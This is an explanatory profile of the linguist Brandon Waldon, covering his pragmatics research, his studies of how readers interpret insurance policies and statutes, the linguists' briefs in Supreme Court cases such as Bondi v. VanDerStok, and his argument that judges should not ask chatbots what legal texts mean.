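# Brandon Waldon: linguist and scholar of legal interpretation

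## Who is Brandon Waldon, and how did a linguist come to work on law?

Brandon Waldon is an American linguist who studies how context and linguistic structure determine what people mean, and applies that work to statutes and contracts. He has been an assistant professor of linguistics and philosophy at the University of South Carolina since August 2025. In the debate on artificial intelligence, he is best known for arguing, with the law professor Kevin Tobia and others, that judges should not ask chatbots what legal texts mean. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next word or word part.

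### Career

The University of South Carolina's page on Brandon Waldon lists a BA in linguistics from the University of Chicago in 2015 and a PhD in linguistics from Stanford in 2024. Between the two, he held a Fulbright scholarship at Leibniz-ZAS, a linguistics research institute in Berlin. According to his website, his Stanford advisers were Cleo Condoravdi, who works on the formal analysis of meaning, and Judith Degen, who studies language in use through experiments and computer models. His later work draws on both kinds of training.

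He spent the academic year 2024–25 at Georgetown University as a postdoctoral researcher in computer science, linguistics and the public policy school's Massive Data Institute, not on the law faculty. His links to law were his project, "Linguistic Perspectives on Legal Interpretation", and one of his mentors, Tobia, who teaches at the law school. Georgetown University's *Brandon Waldon* page lists Nathan Schneider, a computational linguist, as his other mentor. Waldon was also a Fritz Fellow in Georgetown's Tech & Society Initiative that year. South Carolina had already announced his appointment, with philosophy as his home department, in *The Linguistics Program welcomes two new faculty members!* (2024).

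### Semantics, pragmatics and the word "some"

Linguists divide the study of meaning into semantics, which covers what words and sentences mean, and pragmatics, which covers what speakers convey by using them in context. On the usual semantic analysis, "Some of the guests left" is true even if every guest left. But most hearers conclude that somebody stayed, because a speaker who knew that everyone had left would normally have said "all". Linguists call this a scalar inference, since "some" and "all" sit on a scale from weaker to stronger.

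Much of Waldon's theoretical work uses the rational speech act framework, which turns that piece of reasoning into arithmetic. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) applied it to "some" and to number words. The framework has three layers. A literal listener knows only which sentences are true in which situations. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice to the situation the speaker probably had in view. In the version that Waldon and Degen, in *Modeling Behavior in Truth Value Judgment Task Experiments* (2020), adopt, the layers look like this:

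Literal listener: L0(m | u) ∝ T(u, m) × P(m)

Speaker: S1(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (ln L0(m | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L1(m | u) ∝ S1(u | m) × P(m)

Here m is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(m) is how likely the state was before anyone spoke. T(u, m) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. C(u) measures the effort of producing the utterance, for instance by its length. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker prefers more useful utterances, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

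Suppose only two states are possible, "some but not all" and "all", each with probability 1/2. The speaker can say "some", which is true in both states, or "all", which is true only in the second. The cost term is 0 for both utterances, and α is 1. A literal listener who hears "some" still assigns probability 1/2 to each state, while one who hears "all" becomes certain of the second.

If some but not all of the guests left, "some" is the only true choice, so the speaker says it with probability 1. If all of them left, the literal listener would give the right state a probability of 1/2 on hearing "some" and 1 on hearing "all". The speaker therefore chooses between "some" and "all" in a ratio of one to two, and says "some" with probability 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" weighs 1 × 1/2 against 1/3 × 1/2, which normalize to 3/4 for "some but not all" and 1/4 for "all". The probability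 of "some but not all" has risen from 1/2 to 3/4 without any change in what "some" literally means. With α at 4, which makes the speaker favor the more informative word more strongly, it rises to 17/18.

The model gives degrees of belief rather than all-or-nothing inferences, and these depend on what the listener thinks the speaker knows. For example, if someone who saw only half the guests leave says that "some" left, that is poor evidence that anyone stayed. Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested a prediction of this kind in two experiments and found a good fit with people's judgments.

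Waldon and Degen used the framework to study what people are doing when they call a sentence right or wrong. They reanalysed an experiment in which Masoud Jasbi and colleagues showed 200 people cards with one or two animals on them, while a blindfolded cartoon character named Bob guessed what was on each card. When a card showed a cat and a dog and Bob guessed "There is a cat or a dog", the guess was true but weak. Given only "right" and "wrong" as options, about half the people chose each. Given four or five options, they most often picked "kinda right" for such guesses. Oddly, when the card showed just a cat, many people with the finer scale also gave partial credit to "There is a cat and a dog", which is false.

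Researchers had usually taken an answer of "wrong" in such tasks as a sign that the person had drawn the scalar inference. Waldon and Degen propose that people instead rate a sentence by how likely a cooperative speaker would be to say it about that card, and that they expect speakers to occasionally say something false but partly useful. If they are right, a yes-or-no judgment doesn't directly measure a sentence's meaning, because the judgment partly depends on which answers are offered. The same caution applies to surveys that ask whether a legal term covers a set of facts.

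A second experiment challenged the worked example, which takes the literal meaning of "some" as given. In *Symmetric alternatives and semantic uncertainty modulate scalar inference* (2020), Waldon and Degen had 480 people recruited online match sentences to pictures. Some trials paired "some" with a picture in which all the symbols fitted the description. After those trials, people drew the "not all" inference much less often than after a neutral arithmetic task. Reading sentences with "all" beforehand had no detectable effect of its own. Waldon and Degen concluded that listeners are partly unsure what "some" conventionally means and adjust their understanding as they encounter it in use.

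### "It must be raining"

The other strand of Waldon's theoretical work concerns epistemic modality, the use of words such as "must" and "might" to mark what is necessary or possible given what someone knows. A person who sees wet umbrellas come through the door can naturally say, "It must be raining," but the same remark sounds odd from someone watching the rain through a window, who should just say, "It is raining." "Must" seems to signal a conclusion drawn from evidence, and although it sounds strong, it commits the speaker to less than the plain statement does.

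Theorists disagree about why. In Angelika Kratzer's account, "must" ranges over every possibility that fits both what the speaker knows and what the speaker assumes. Because the assumptions can be false, the claim is weaker than a bare assertion. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies leave out the assumptions. They argue that "It must be raining" rules out dry weather entirely, and that it sounds odd at the window because a separate rule governs when speakers may use "must". A third group treats "must" as a statement about probability.

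In *Linguistic interpretation as inference under argument system uncertainty* (2020), Waldon objects to an assumption all three share, that the speaker is fully certain which premises are available to reason from. Real speakers hold their premises with varying confidence and often never state them, so listeners have to guess. Waldon starts from an older proposal by Matthew Stone, on which a "must" claim is true when an argument evident from the context justifies the conclusion, given a stock of facts and rules of thumb. He then allows the speaker to be unsure which stock is right. "It must be raining" is true if the argument for rain succeeds in a large enough share of the candidate stocks, and the listener has to infer what share is large enough.

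Waldon uses the example of a match that everyone knows was wet and that somebody struck. One rule of thumb holds that struck matches light, another that wet matches do not, and a third that lit things are hot. If a speaker says, "The match must have lit," a pragmatic listener learns something about the match and also that the speaker evidently gives little weight to the rule about wet matches. The listener's opinion on whether the speaker accepts the third rule rightly stays the same, because heat has no bearing on whether the match lit. Waldon computed this by simulation, with uniform starting beliefs and a value of α that he calls arbitrary. The simulation shows that the theory produces sensible inferences, but experiments are needed to test whether people actually reason this way.

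The dissertation, *Probabilistic language understanding and formal linguistic theory: The case of epistemic modality*, grew out of the same concerns. In it, Waldon asks what computational models add to formal linguistics, which describes meaning with the tools of logic. He argues in the abstract that these models are useful for more than testing theories that formal linguists have already built, and he makes the case with two studies in Bayesian pragmatics, the family of models that includes the rational speech act framework.

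The first study compares Kratzer's kind of theory of "must" and "might" with the probabilistic kind. It places both in a model of how listeners interpret speakers, which reveals basic similarities that earlier comparisons had hidden. The second study uses the models to compare new hypotheses about how context changes what artifact nouns cover. These are words for made things, such as "vehicle" and "electronic device". He concludes that modelling and formal theory correct and extend each other, and that neither is subordinate to the other or replaces it. The final title mentions only epistemic modality, so the nouns may have a smaller place in the finished work than in the abstract. They matter more to his legal work than "must" does, because statutes regulate vehicles, devices and weapons by name.

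### The route into law

Linguists can contribute to American law because judges often justify their decisions by appealing to ordinary meaning, which is what a legal text would convey to an ordinary speaker. Mouritsen's *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* traces the standard legal definition, under which a court gives words their ordinary sense without looking to outside signs of what the author intended. Textualism, a theory built on this practice, holds that judges should interpret a law by what its text communicates to an ordinary or reasonable reader, not by its drafters' aims or a ruling's consequences. According to Tobia and Waldon's *Linguistics and Textualism* (2026), it is now the dominant theory of statutory interpretation in the United States, and every sitting Supreme Court justice practises it.

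A judge who reasons in this way has to make claims about English. Tobia and Waldon cite a 2016 dissent in which Justice Elena Kagan imagined a friend who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie". Kagan argued that anyone would understand the actor, too, to be involved with that film, and that this ordinary understanding should settle how to read a criminal statute with a similar list. Linguists study whether a phrase at the end of a list applies to every item in it. Tobia and Waldon argue that judges are already doing linguistics, so anyone who wants to keep the discipline out of the discussion should explain why.

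They keep that argument modest. They do not defend textualism, and they stress that linguistics often undercuts textualist rulings. Linguistics sometimes gives a judge better grounds for thinking that a text has no single answer, and it cannot determine how much weight to give precedent.

Waldon's own legal work began at Stanford, before he held any post alongside a law professor. Part of it is experimental jurisprudence, which uses experiments and surveys to study legal concepts and legal language. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public whether insurance policies covered particular losses, and tested how well an LLM could predict how far people would agree. The co-authors included Degen, as well as Megan Ma, who worked at Stanford Law School's centre for legal informatics. Studying "wind damage" was close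 to studying "some", since in both cases the researcher asks what the words convey to readers and how much readers differ.

Condoravdi and Waldon also joined three other scholars, including Jasbi, in an amicus brief (a submission to a court by people who are not parties to the case) in *Campos-Chaves v. Garland*, an immigration case that the Supreme Court decided in 2024. In 2025, Condoravdi, Waldon, Tobia, Schneider and the linguist James Pustejovsky published an article that extended the work on artifact nouns to statutes.

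Tobia contributes the legal expertise to the partnership. He and Waldon both worked on the linguists' brief in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, a firearms case that the Supreme Court decided in 2025, and they wrote the defence of linguistics in textualism together. Schneider works with Waldon more on grammar and computation. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in computational linguistics, lists their joint project Legal-CGEL, a collection of legal sentences, initially from US statutes, that the team is annotating for grammatical structure. With Abhishek Purushothama and Junghyun Min, Waldon and Schneider also tested how consistently LLMs answer questions of legal interpretation. Two other computational linguists, Amir Zeldes and Ethan Wilcox, joined Waldon, Schneider and Tobia in writing the 2025 *Georgetown Law Journal* article arguing against asking chatbots what the law means.

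## What has he shown about how people read statutes and contracts?

Waldon's main experimental finding about legal language is that readers disagree about its meaning more than they realize. He and his colleagues found this for insurance policies in 2023. In later work, mostly on statutes, he has tried to explain what causes these disagreements. He has twice helped present this explanation to the Supreme Court in cases about ordinary meaning.

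### Insurance policies and false consensus

The 2023 study repeated, on a larger scale, an experiment that Lawrence Solan and two colleagues had published in 2008. They asked lay people and American judges whether an insurance policy covered a loss, when the answer depended on the meaning of "pollution" or "earth movement". People split roughly evenly, yet they tended to think that most others agreed with them. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view false consensus bias.

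Solan's team had tested only those two terms. Waldon and colleagues tested 25, taken from an insurer's public explanations of its policies. They wrote 46 stories in three versions each, for 138 scenarios. In one story, Tom's home policy covers "wind damage", defined as "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the first version, a strong wind damages his roof, and the researchers expected readers to find the loss covered. In the second, Tom is working on the roof in the same wind when his phone rings, and he drops a heavy toolbox on it. In the third, the wind drives waves from a lake against the house, and the waves damage the roof. The researchers expected this version to divide people, because "damage from wind" may or may not include damage the wind causes by moving water.

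They recruited 1,380 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person read one scenario of each kind, each about a different term, and answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide" when asked whether the policy covered the claim. They then estimated how many of 100 participants would give the same answer. The researchers excluded 34 people who gave the unexpected answer to both of the supposedly clear scenarios and 8 who reported a native language other than English, leaving 1,338. Some later papers give 1,346, which matches the total before those eight were removed.

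In scenarios the researchers considered clearly covered, 89% of answers were "yes", but in those they considered clearly not covered, only 72% were "no". In the controversial scenarios, people overestimated how many others agreed with them by an average of 15.3 percentage points, which is roughly like guessing that 65 people in 100 agree when 50 do.

People's guesses also rose by only about a fifth of a point for each extra point of real agreement, and in some scenarios where nearly everyone agreed, people slightly underestimated the consensus. Someone who guessed 65 or 70 every time would produce much of the same pattern. The evidence that people are poor judges of agreement is therefore at least as clear as the evidence that they think others are like them.

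The researchers found that they had made the same error themselves. In one of the identity theft stories, for example, the answers were much the same in all three versions, although they had written one version to be clearly covered and another to be clearly not covered. Some of these policies stated their coverage through an exclusion, and readers find negative constructions harder to process, but the team left that possible explanation for later work. They also could not fully explain the 72%. Readers may sympathize with policyholders, or the scenarios may have been less clear than the researchers thought.

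False consensus matters in court because several legal rules apply only when a text is unclear. Courts read an unclear insurance clause against the company that drafted it, and an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. A judge who mistakes a personal reading for the obvious one may never apply those rules. However, Waldon's team tested only the public, so the evidence that judges share the bias comes from Solan's smaller experiment.

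The team also tried to predict the answers with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT line. They gave it each scenario and had it fill in how many of 100 English speakers would think the claim was covered. It answered "ninety" 64% of the time and "eighty" 34% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 19% of the variation between scenarios. When they also gave it nine scenarios with the real results, that figure rose to 33%, but its answers were still too high. In one scenario, lightning cuts the power, and a man takes a candle to his attic, drops it and burns most of his roof. Only 3% of people thought his storm insurance covered the fire, but the model's most frequent answer, even with examples, was "ninety". The model is now several generations old, and *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports tests of newer models on the same scenarios.

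### When is an unfinished table a table?

The insurance study measured disagreement but did not explain it. Waldon's work on artifact nouns, which are words for things people make, such as "table" or "firearm", offers an explanation for one common kind of dispute. In *Reading Law with Linguistics*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues (2025) point out that courts often have to decide what such words cover, for example whether a floating home is a "vessel".

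The article draws on a 1991 theory by James Pustejovsky, one of its authors. He proposed that the meaning of such a noun has four facets: what the thing consists of, what sets it apart from other things, what it is for, and how it came about. Different sentences emphasize different facets. "Noel began a novel" can mean that Noel began reading it, which is what novels are for, or writing it, which is how they come about.

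The same flexibility determines whether a noun covers an unfinished object. If someone asks you to put dinner on the table, a flat box of IKEA parts doesn't count. But someone who has just bought that box can truthfully say, "I bought a new table." The object has to be usable now for the dinner request, but its intended use is enough when describing the purchase. Tobia and Waldon say in their later defence of the theory that "table" on its own is underspecified. A careful speaker who is asked whether an unassembled table is a table should ask what the context is.

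A judge therefore can't infer from a count of newspaper uses that the ordinary meaning of "firearm" excludes a kit. Most of those uses presumably refer to finished guns, just as most uses of "table" refer to finished tables. But the count shows only which objects people mention most often, not how they would use the word about a kit in a context that made its design important.

In *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation* (2023), Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues found experimentally that telling people a rule's purpose systematically changed which objects they thought its artifact nouns covered. The finding bears on an old dispute in legal philosophy. In 1958 H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule banning vehicles from a park and argued that the text alone settles the clear cases, such as cars. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working Second World War truck that some residents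 want to mount in the park as a memorial. The ban doesn't seem to apply to it, even though it is plainly a truck. Fuller took this to show that a reader always needs the rule's purpose.

Waldon and his co-authors propose a third answer, using a version of the example in which the truck no longer works. They argue that readers of a rule about parks take "vehicle" to mean something that can function as one, so the memorial falls outside the word's meaning in that context and nobody has to override the text. This works less well for Fuller's own truck, which could still be driven. It also still relies on purpose, though at an earlier stage, to determine what the word means, so judges who distrust appeals to purpose may still object.

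### Gun kits: *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

The theory soon became relevant to a real case involving the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Act requires gun dealers to obtain licences, run background checks and keep sales records, and makers to mark their guns with serial numbers. Congress defined "firearm" to include any weapon that will, "is designed to" or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive. A second clause adds "the frame or receiver of any such weapon", the part that houses the firing mechanism.

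Companies had begun to sell kits that buyers could turn into working guns at home, often without background checks or serial numbers. Police submitted about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, the ATF, issued a rule that applied the Act to some kits and to some unfinished frames and receivers. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, and an appeals court held that the Act covered none of these products. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

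Waldon, Tobia and their colleagues had filed a brief on the government's side. They argued that "firearm" and "weapon" are artifact nouns, so readers can't tell from the words alone whether a kit qualifies. They said Congress had supplied the missing context by writing a definition that refers to design and ready conversion. They also pointed to the word "such" in the second clause, which refers back to the weapons in the first. If a kit counts as a weapon under the first clause, the nearly complete receiver inside it should count under the second.

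The linguists also collected evidence of usage. One seller's website described a pistol kit as "a powerful and compact firearm". In a survey, most ordinary Americans classed a gun parts kit as a firearm, and the share was higher in a separate group that read the statutory definition. People judged gun kits and bicycle kits somewhat differently, so analogy is a risky way to settle the legal question. The survey results also need caution, because Waldon's earlier work with Degen suggests that the answer options can affect how people judge borderline descriptions. The higher share in the second group is therefore more informative than the size of the majority in the first, because it tests what the theory predicts about context.

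Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion used the term "artifact noun" and much of the argument that goes with it. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court’s Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns* quotes his example of a friend who speaks of the table he just bought at IKEA, though it still needs hours of assembly. Gorsuch added that people still call a rifle a rifle when its owner has taken it apart for travel. He wrote that the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contains every necessary part and takes about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools, had an obvious intended function and met the definition. According to Tobia and Waldon, the majority also adopted the point about "such". All the overlaps they list come from the linguistic theory, not the survey.

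The justices also had other grounds. Congress had named starter guns as weapons, although these need conversion before they can fire a projectile, and the ATF had regulated some unfinished frames and receivers for decades. The ruling was limited. The challengers had claimed that the agency could regulate no kits, so one clear example of a kit it could regulate was enough to defeat them. The Court accepted that some kits may be too incomplete to count.

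Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, objecting to the majority's reliance on the linguists. He wrote that how people casually talk about unfinished things was irrelevant because lawmakers are expected to draft with precision. He said the majority was "[d]ressing up colloquial usage with the 'artifact noun' label". He argued that the Act, read as a whole, excluded unfinished parts from "frame or receiver" because Congress had included language about conversion in the first clause and left it out of the second.

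This is a serious argument when applied to frames and receivers, and the linguists concede that the question would be easier if Congress had repeated the wording. Their answer depends on how much the word "such" can carry over. It is strongest for a receiver sold in a complete kit. The inference is less direct for an unfinished receiver sold alone, because there may be no kit that already qualifies as a weapon.

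No one can show that linguistics decided the case. Tobia and Waldon grant that the justices may have had policy worries about ghost guns and then explained their votes in textualist terms. But the opinion does show that seven justices were willing to give linguistic theory as a reason.

### Delivery drivers: *Flowers Foods v. Brock*

In January 2026 Waldon and Tobia joined another brief by linguists, this time on behalf of a worker. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce agreements to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Congress exempted the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees, and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". The worker, Angelo Brock, delivered baked goods from a warehouse in Denver to shops in Colorado. The goods had come from other states, but Brock never crossed a state line on his route. When he sued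 Flowers Foods over his pay, the company tried to send the case to arbitration.

Much of the earlier argument had been about whether Brock's short trips were part of the bread's longer journey. The linguists began with the word "class". According to the University of South Carolina's *USC linguist weighs in on Supreme Court case Flowers Foods v. Brock*, Waldon contributed to this core analysis, helped draft the brief and compiled language data for it.

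Their argument relies on generic sentences, which describe a kind of thing and tolerate exceptions. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true, though only a small minority of mosquitoes do. And if all nine Supreme Court justices happened to have even Social Security numbers, it would still sound wrong to say, "Supreme Court justices have even Social Security numbers." Counting members therefore can't explain which generic sentences people accept. The linguists looked instead to propensity, a tendency that distinguishes the class from others and stems from something its members are or do.

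On this reading of the statute, seamen as a class engage in interstate commerce even if one of them works only on a freighter between Hawaiian islands. Truck drivers do too, so Brock, as a truck driver, qualifies wherever he drives. The reasoning can also exclude people. A tour guide at the Four Corners Monument, where four states meet, may cross state lines all day, but tour guides as a class do not engage in interstate commerce.

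The argument works only if "truck driver" is the right class for Brock, rather than "transportation worker" or "intrastate truck driver". In 2001 the Court had interpreted the end of the list using *ejusdem generis*, a rule that a general phrase after a list covers only things of the same kind as those listed. The linguists tried to define "the same kind" more exactly for this list. Seamen and railroad employees are classes defined by a mode of transport. "Transportation workers" is too broad, because it would include both named groups and make the list pointless, while "suburban rail employees" is too narrow.

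The class also has to be well established, and linguists have a test for that. "The Coke bottle has a narrow neck" can describe Coke bottles in general, but "The green bottle has a narrow neck" can normally describe only one particular bottle. The brief showed that writers in the 1920s used "the seaman", "the railroad employee" and "the truck driver" to refer to those classes of workers in general. "The airline pilot who flies across multiple states" does not have this general meaning.

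This choice of class is probably the most vulnerable step. "The delivery driver" seems to pass the bottle test about as easily as "the truck driver", and a court that chose it might see mainly local work. The linguists could answer that the class must be named by a mode of transport and that "delivery driver" names a task. But they derive that requirement from a list with only two named examples.

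The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Brock on May 28, 2026. It held that the exemption is not limited to workers who cross state lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Arbitration Act Exemption for Transportation Workers* (2026). Gorsuch again wrote the opinion, but the reasoning in its official summary, read aloud on the podcast Supreme Court Decision Syllabus, differs from the linguists'. The Court reasoned that interstate commerce included carrying goods from a point in one state to a point in another, that much of such a journey may lie within a single state, and that a person can "at least sometimes" take part in it without leaving that state. It supported this reading with *The Daniel Ball*, an old precedent.

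That reasoning depends on the bread's journey and Brock's part in it, and it would hold even if nobody read "class of workers" generically. The Court reached the outcome the linguists wanted, but its ruling is narrower and is weak evidence for their theory. Hillier, in *No Limit*, quotes Gorsuch's remark that Flowers had only one theory, about crossing state lines. The Court could reject that theory without deciding that truck drivers qualify as a class.

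### The objection to linguists in court

Linguists have seldom had this much attention from the Supreme Court. A study that Tobia and Waldon cite counted 33 linguistics briefs there in almost a century. The justices cited only seven of them in any opinion, and only two in a majority opinion. Those two were the *VanDerStok* brief and one that Justice Antonin Scalia dismissed in a 2008 gun case.

In *Linguistics and Textualism*, Tobia and Waldon argue that linguists can help with the general rules judges use and with the theory of interpretation, as well as with individual cases. Judges often justify the rules as descriptions of how people read. Tobia and two other scholars tested this by asking people whether a law on "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages" covered orange juice. Most said no, as the rule *ejusdem generis* predicts. Some of the other rules they tested did not match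 what people thought.

Waldon had challenged a rule of this kind in the brief for *Campos-Chaves v. Garland*. The rule concerns statutes that require a person to prove that he has "not A, B, or C" or "not A, B, and C". In a handbook, Scalia and Bryan Garner say that "or" requires proof that none of the three is true, while "and" requires only proof that not all three are. They support this with De Morgan's laws, which state how "not" combines with "and" and "or" in formal logic. Waldon and the other linguists called this a category error because De Morgan's laws apply to a formula whose structure is already fixed, whereas an English sentence may have more than one structure, and readers use context to choose between them. The linguists supported their argument with examples of how people use the words.

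Jesse Cross, a law professor, has made the fullest case against such work. Cross argues that *VanDerStok* started a "Linguistic Textualism" whose followers look for everyday meanings where a statute has technical ones, concentrate on isolated words, and ignore how Congress has changed the text over time. The first complaint is close to Thomas's, and it is the main objection to linguists' evidence in court. How people talk about kits and tables may be the wrong evidence for the meaning of a technical law.

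Tobia and Waldon reply that linguists study technical language as well as casual talk, and that an ordinary reader often expects a legal term to have a legal meaning. Nobody in *VanDerStok* thought that "firearm" had only its everyday sense, since the Act's definition covers silencers and even poison gas. They add that Thomas himself had relied on general dictionaries and a popular gunsmithing book in a gun case the year before. On the criticism about isolated words, their whole argument was that "firearm" has no settled limits until the reader looks at the rest of the definition. Their reply is more convincing than the criticism on these two points, at least as a defence of the brief.

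The complaint about history is harder to settle. A 1938 law defined "firearm" to include "any part or parts" of a weapon. The 1968 definition names only the frame or receiver, and Thomas drew extensively on that history. Tobia and Waldon answer that Congress repealed the 1938 law, so it can inform the reading of the present one but has no authority of its own. How much it should inform that reading is a question for legal theory, and they don't claim that linguistics can answer it. Cross accepts that the research on artifact nouns is especially useful for the question about unfinished frames and receivers.

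Tobia and Waldon acknowledge that scholars who support one side may cherry-pick evidence, but they note that judges already rely on examples they have invented. A well-designed survey of hundreds of people who don't know what is at stake should count for at least as much. The insurance study strengthens that reply because it gives a reason to distrust anyone's private sense of what all readers would say. It also found many texts that readers interpret differently, and a survey can't establish a single ordinary meaning for them. Tobia and Waldon agree that a court should not adopt a reading just because 51% of people prefer it.

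## Why does he say judges should not ask chatbots what the law means?

Waldon is replying to Kevin Newsom, a textualist judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, who published his own questions to ChatGPT. In a May 2024 insurance case, Newsom proposed that judges consider using chatbots to investigate ordinary meaning, and he returned to the idea in a criminal case that September. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that judges should not rely on direct queries, which ask a chatbot outright what a legal term means or whether it covers a case. They do think judges can use chatbots to find overlooked arguments.

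### The trampoline and the cashier

In the insurance case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, James Snell had dug a pit in a client's yard, built a retaining wall, installed a trampoline and finished the edge with a wooden cap. A girl allegedly hit her face on the wood. Snell's policy covered "landscaping", and the insurer denied that this work qualified. Newsom consulted dictionaries but found no single test in them. ChatGPT answered that installing an in-ground trampoline could count as landscaping, because it alters an outdoor space for practical or aesthetic purposes. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave a less definite answer.

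Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) sets out Newsom's reasons for taking chatbots' answers seriously. Language models learn from an enormous range of writing, and they can use context to tell a flying bat from a baseball bat. They cost little to use. A judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas few readers know how dictionary editors make their choices. Newsom also thought chatbots had advantages over surveys and corpus linguistics, which searches large collections of text for patterns of use.

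He also worried that chatbots make things up and that their training text may underrepresent people who seldom go online. He feared that lawyers could try different models or wordings until they got a helpful answer, and that courts could drift towards robot judges. He thought chatbots were best used to learn how people use a word, not to apply the word to particular facts, although his trampoline question did the latter.

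The answers did not affect the result. According to the concurrence, reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), Snell had said in his insurance application that he did not do this kind of work, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

In the criminal case, Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a shop cashier, took the money and left within about a minute, apparently without touching the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court in *United States v. Deleon*, held that precedent required the increase because Deleon had left the cashier no choice but to comply. All three judges thought the precedent was wrong.

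Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude for its ordinary meaning. He repeated the question to Claude and was unsettled to get a slightly different answer. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time. He found a "common core" in the 30 answers, which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, applied by touch or with an object. He came to see the variation as a virtue, since real speakers would also word their answers differently.

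But the common core was Newsom's own summary. One of Claude's answers in his appendix lists blocking a person's path, which can be done without touching the person or using a device. Also, 30 answers to one question can't show how chatbots would answer if a judge worded it differently.

Other judges have since consulted chatbots, though not always about meaning. Niya Ross was convicted of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car on a 98-degree day. In *Ross v. United States*, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed her conviction, with separate opinions by Shanker, Howard and Deahl (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT in Discussing Whether "Common Knowledge" Inference* (2025) quotes the majority's point that the evidence did not establish the temperature inside the car.

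Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether such conditions would be likely to harm a dog, beyond a reasonable doubt. According to the National Law Review, its answer was yes. The majority also discussed ChatGPT, and Judge John Howard connected both uses to Newsom's in a concurrence. *Ross* shows judges growing more willing to consult chatbots. But these judges were asking what people commonly know about dogs in hot cars, not what a word in the statute meant, so the case offers little support for Newsom's method.

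### How a chatbot learns to answer

Waldon and colleagues base much of their case on how developers build chatbots. In pretraining, the first stage, the network starts with random numerical settings, known as weights, and a program adjusts them over trillions of examples to improve the network's predictions of the next word. Given "For a long time I went to bed", a well-trained model should assign a high probability to "early" and a low one to "crackers".

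A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer requests. The authors asked davinci-002, an older OpenAI model of this kind, to write a haiku about Georgetown's football team. The output read like the next line of a notice for a competition whose winners would get a free pass to a game. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote a haiku.

Waldon and his coauthors attribute this difference partly to instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on requests paired with suitable answers. In preference alignment, people or other AI systems then rate possible answers, and developers adjust the model to favor the kinds that score well.

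The finished model still produces only probabilities. Chatbot software adds hidden instructions to the user's question and picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices so that others can repeat them. Any single answer is therefore one of many the same model could have produced.

### Four assumptions behind the direct query

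Newsom's main reason for trusting chatbots was that they learn from everyday language. Waldon and his coauthors call this a myth because the later stages of training use text that nobody produced in everyday conversation. One public instruction dataset, for example, pairs a trivia question about LeBron James with the answer "Los Angeles Lakers". Pretraining text also contains computer code and the output of earlier models.

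This weakens Newsom's argument less than it may seem to. He wrote that the bulk of the training text reflected ordinary use, which could be true even if the final stages are artificial. A dictionary definition can describe everyday speech accurately without being an example of it. Waldon and his coauthors acknowledge that they did not measure how later training affects answers about meaning. They cite work by the law professor Jonathan Choi suggesting that the effect varies with the question and the model family.

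They also challenge the assumption that developers optimize chatbots to make correct statements about language. In a preference dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, a model listed "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung", though only "stung" rhymes. Annotators still gave the answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness, even though Nvidia had screened them for English proficiency and had at least two people review each rating.

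The example shows that developers can reward a bad answer about English, but not how often they do. The middling score for correctness suggests that the annotators noticed something was wrong. The authors acknowledge that they found only a few such cases in two public datasets. Companies keep most of their training data private, so outsiders can't easily find out whether such errors are common.

The third assumption is that a chatbot can accurately report what its model has learned. Querying a chatbot directly elicits a metalinguistic judgment, a statement about language rather than an ordinary use of it. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared such judgments with the probabilities that models assign to sentences. Models generally gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", but their answers about whether a sentence was good English could conflict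 with those probabilities. A model might similarly assign a low probability to "landscaping" as a word for installing play equipment and still answer "yes" when a judge asks whether it fits.

This objection is more fundamental than the first two because it would apply even if the training data were perfect. However, a mismatch between a model's answer and its probabilities doesn't show which is closer to ordinary meaning. People may seldom call an activity "landscaping" because they seldom mention that activity at all, just as newspapers mostly use "firearm" for finished guns. The authors partly allow for this by comparing phrases about similarly common activities. In 2025, they also thought that models probably lacked the abstract reasoning needed to draw original conclusions about usage from examples. That judgment applied to the models of the time, and better reasoning alone would not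 guarantee that a model's answer came from analyzing usage.

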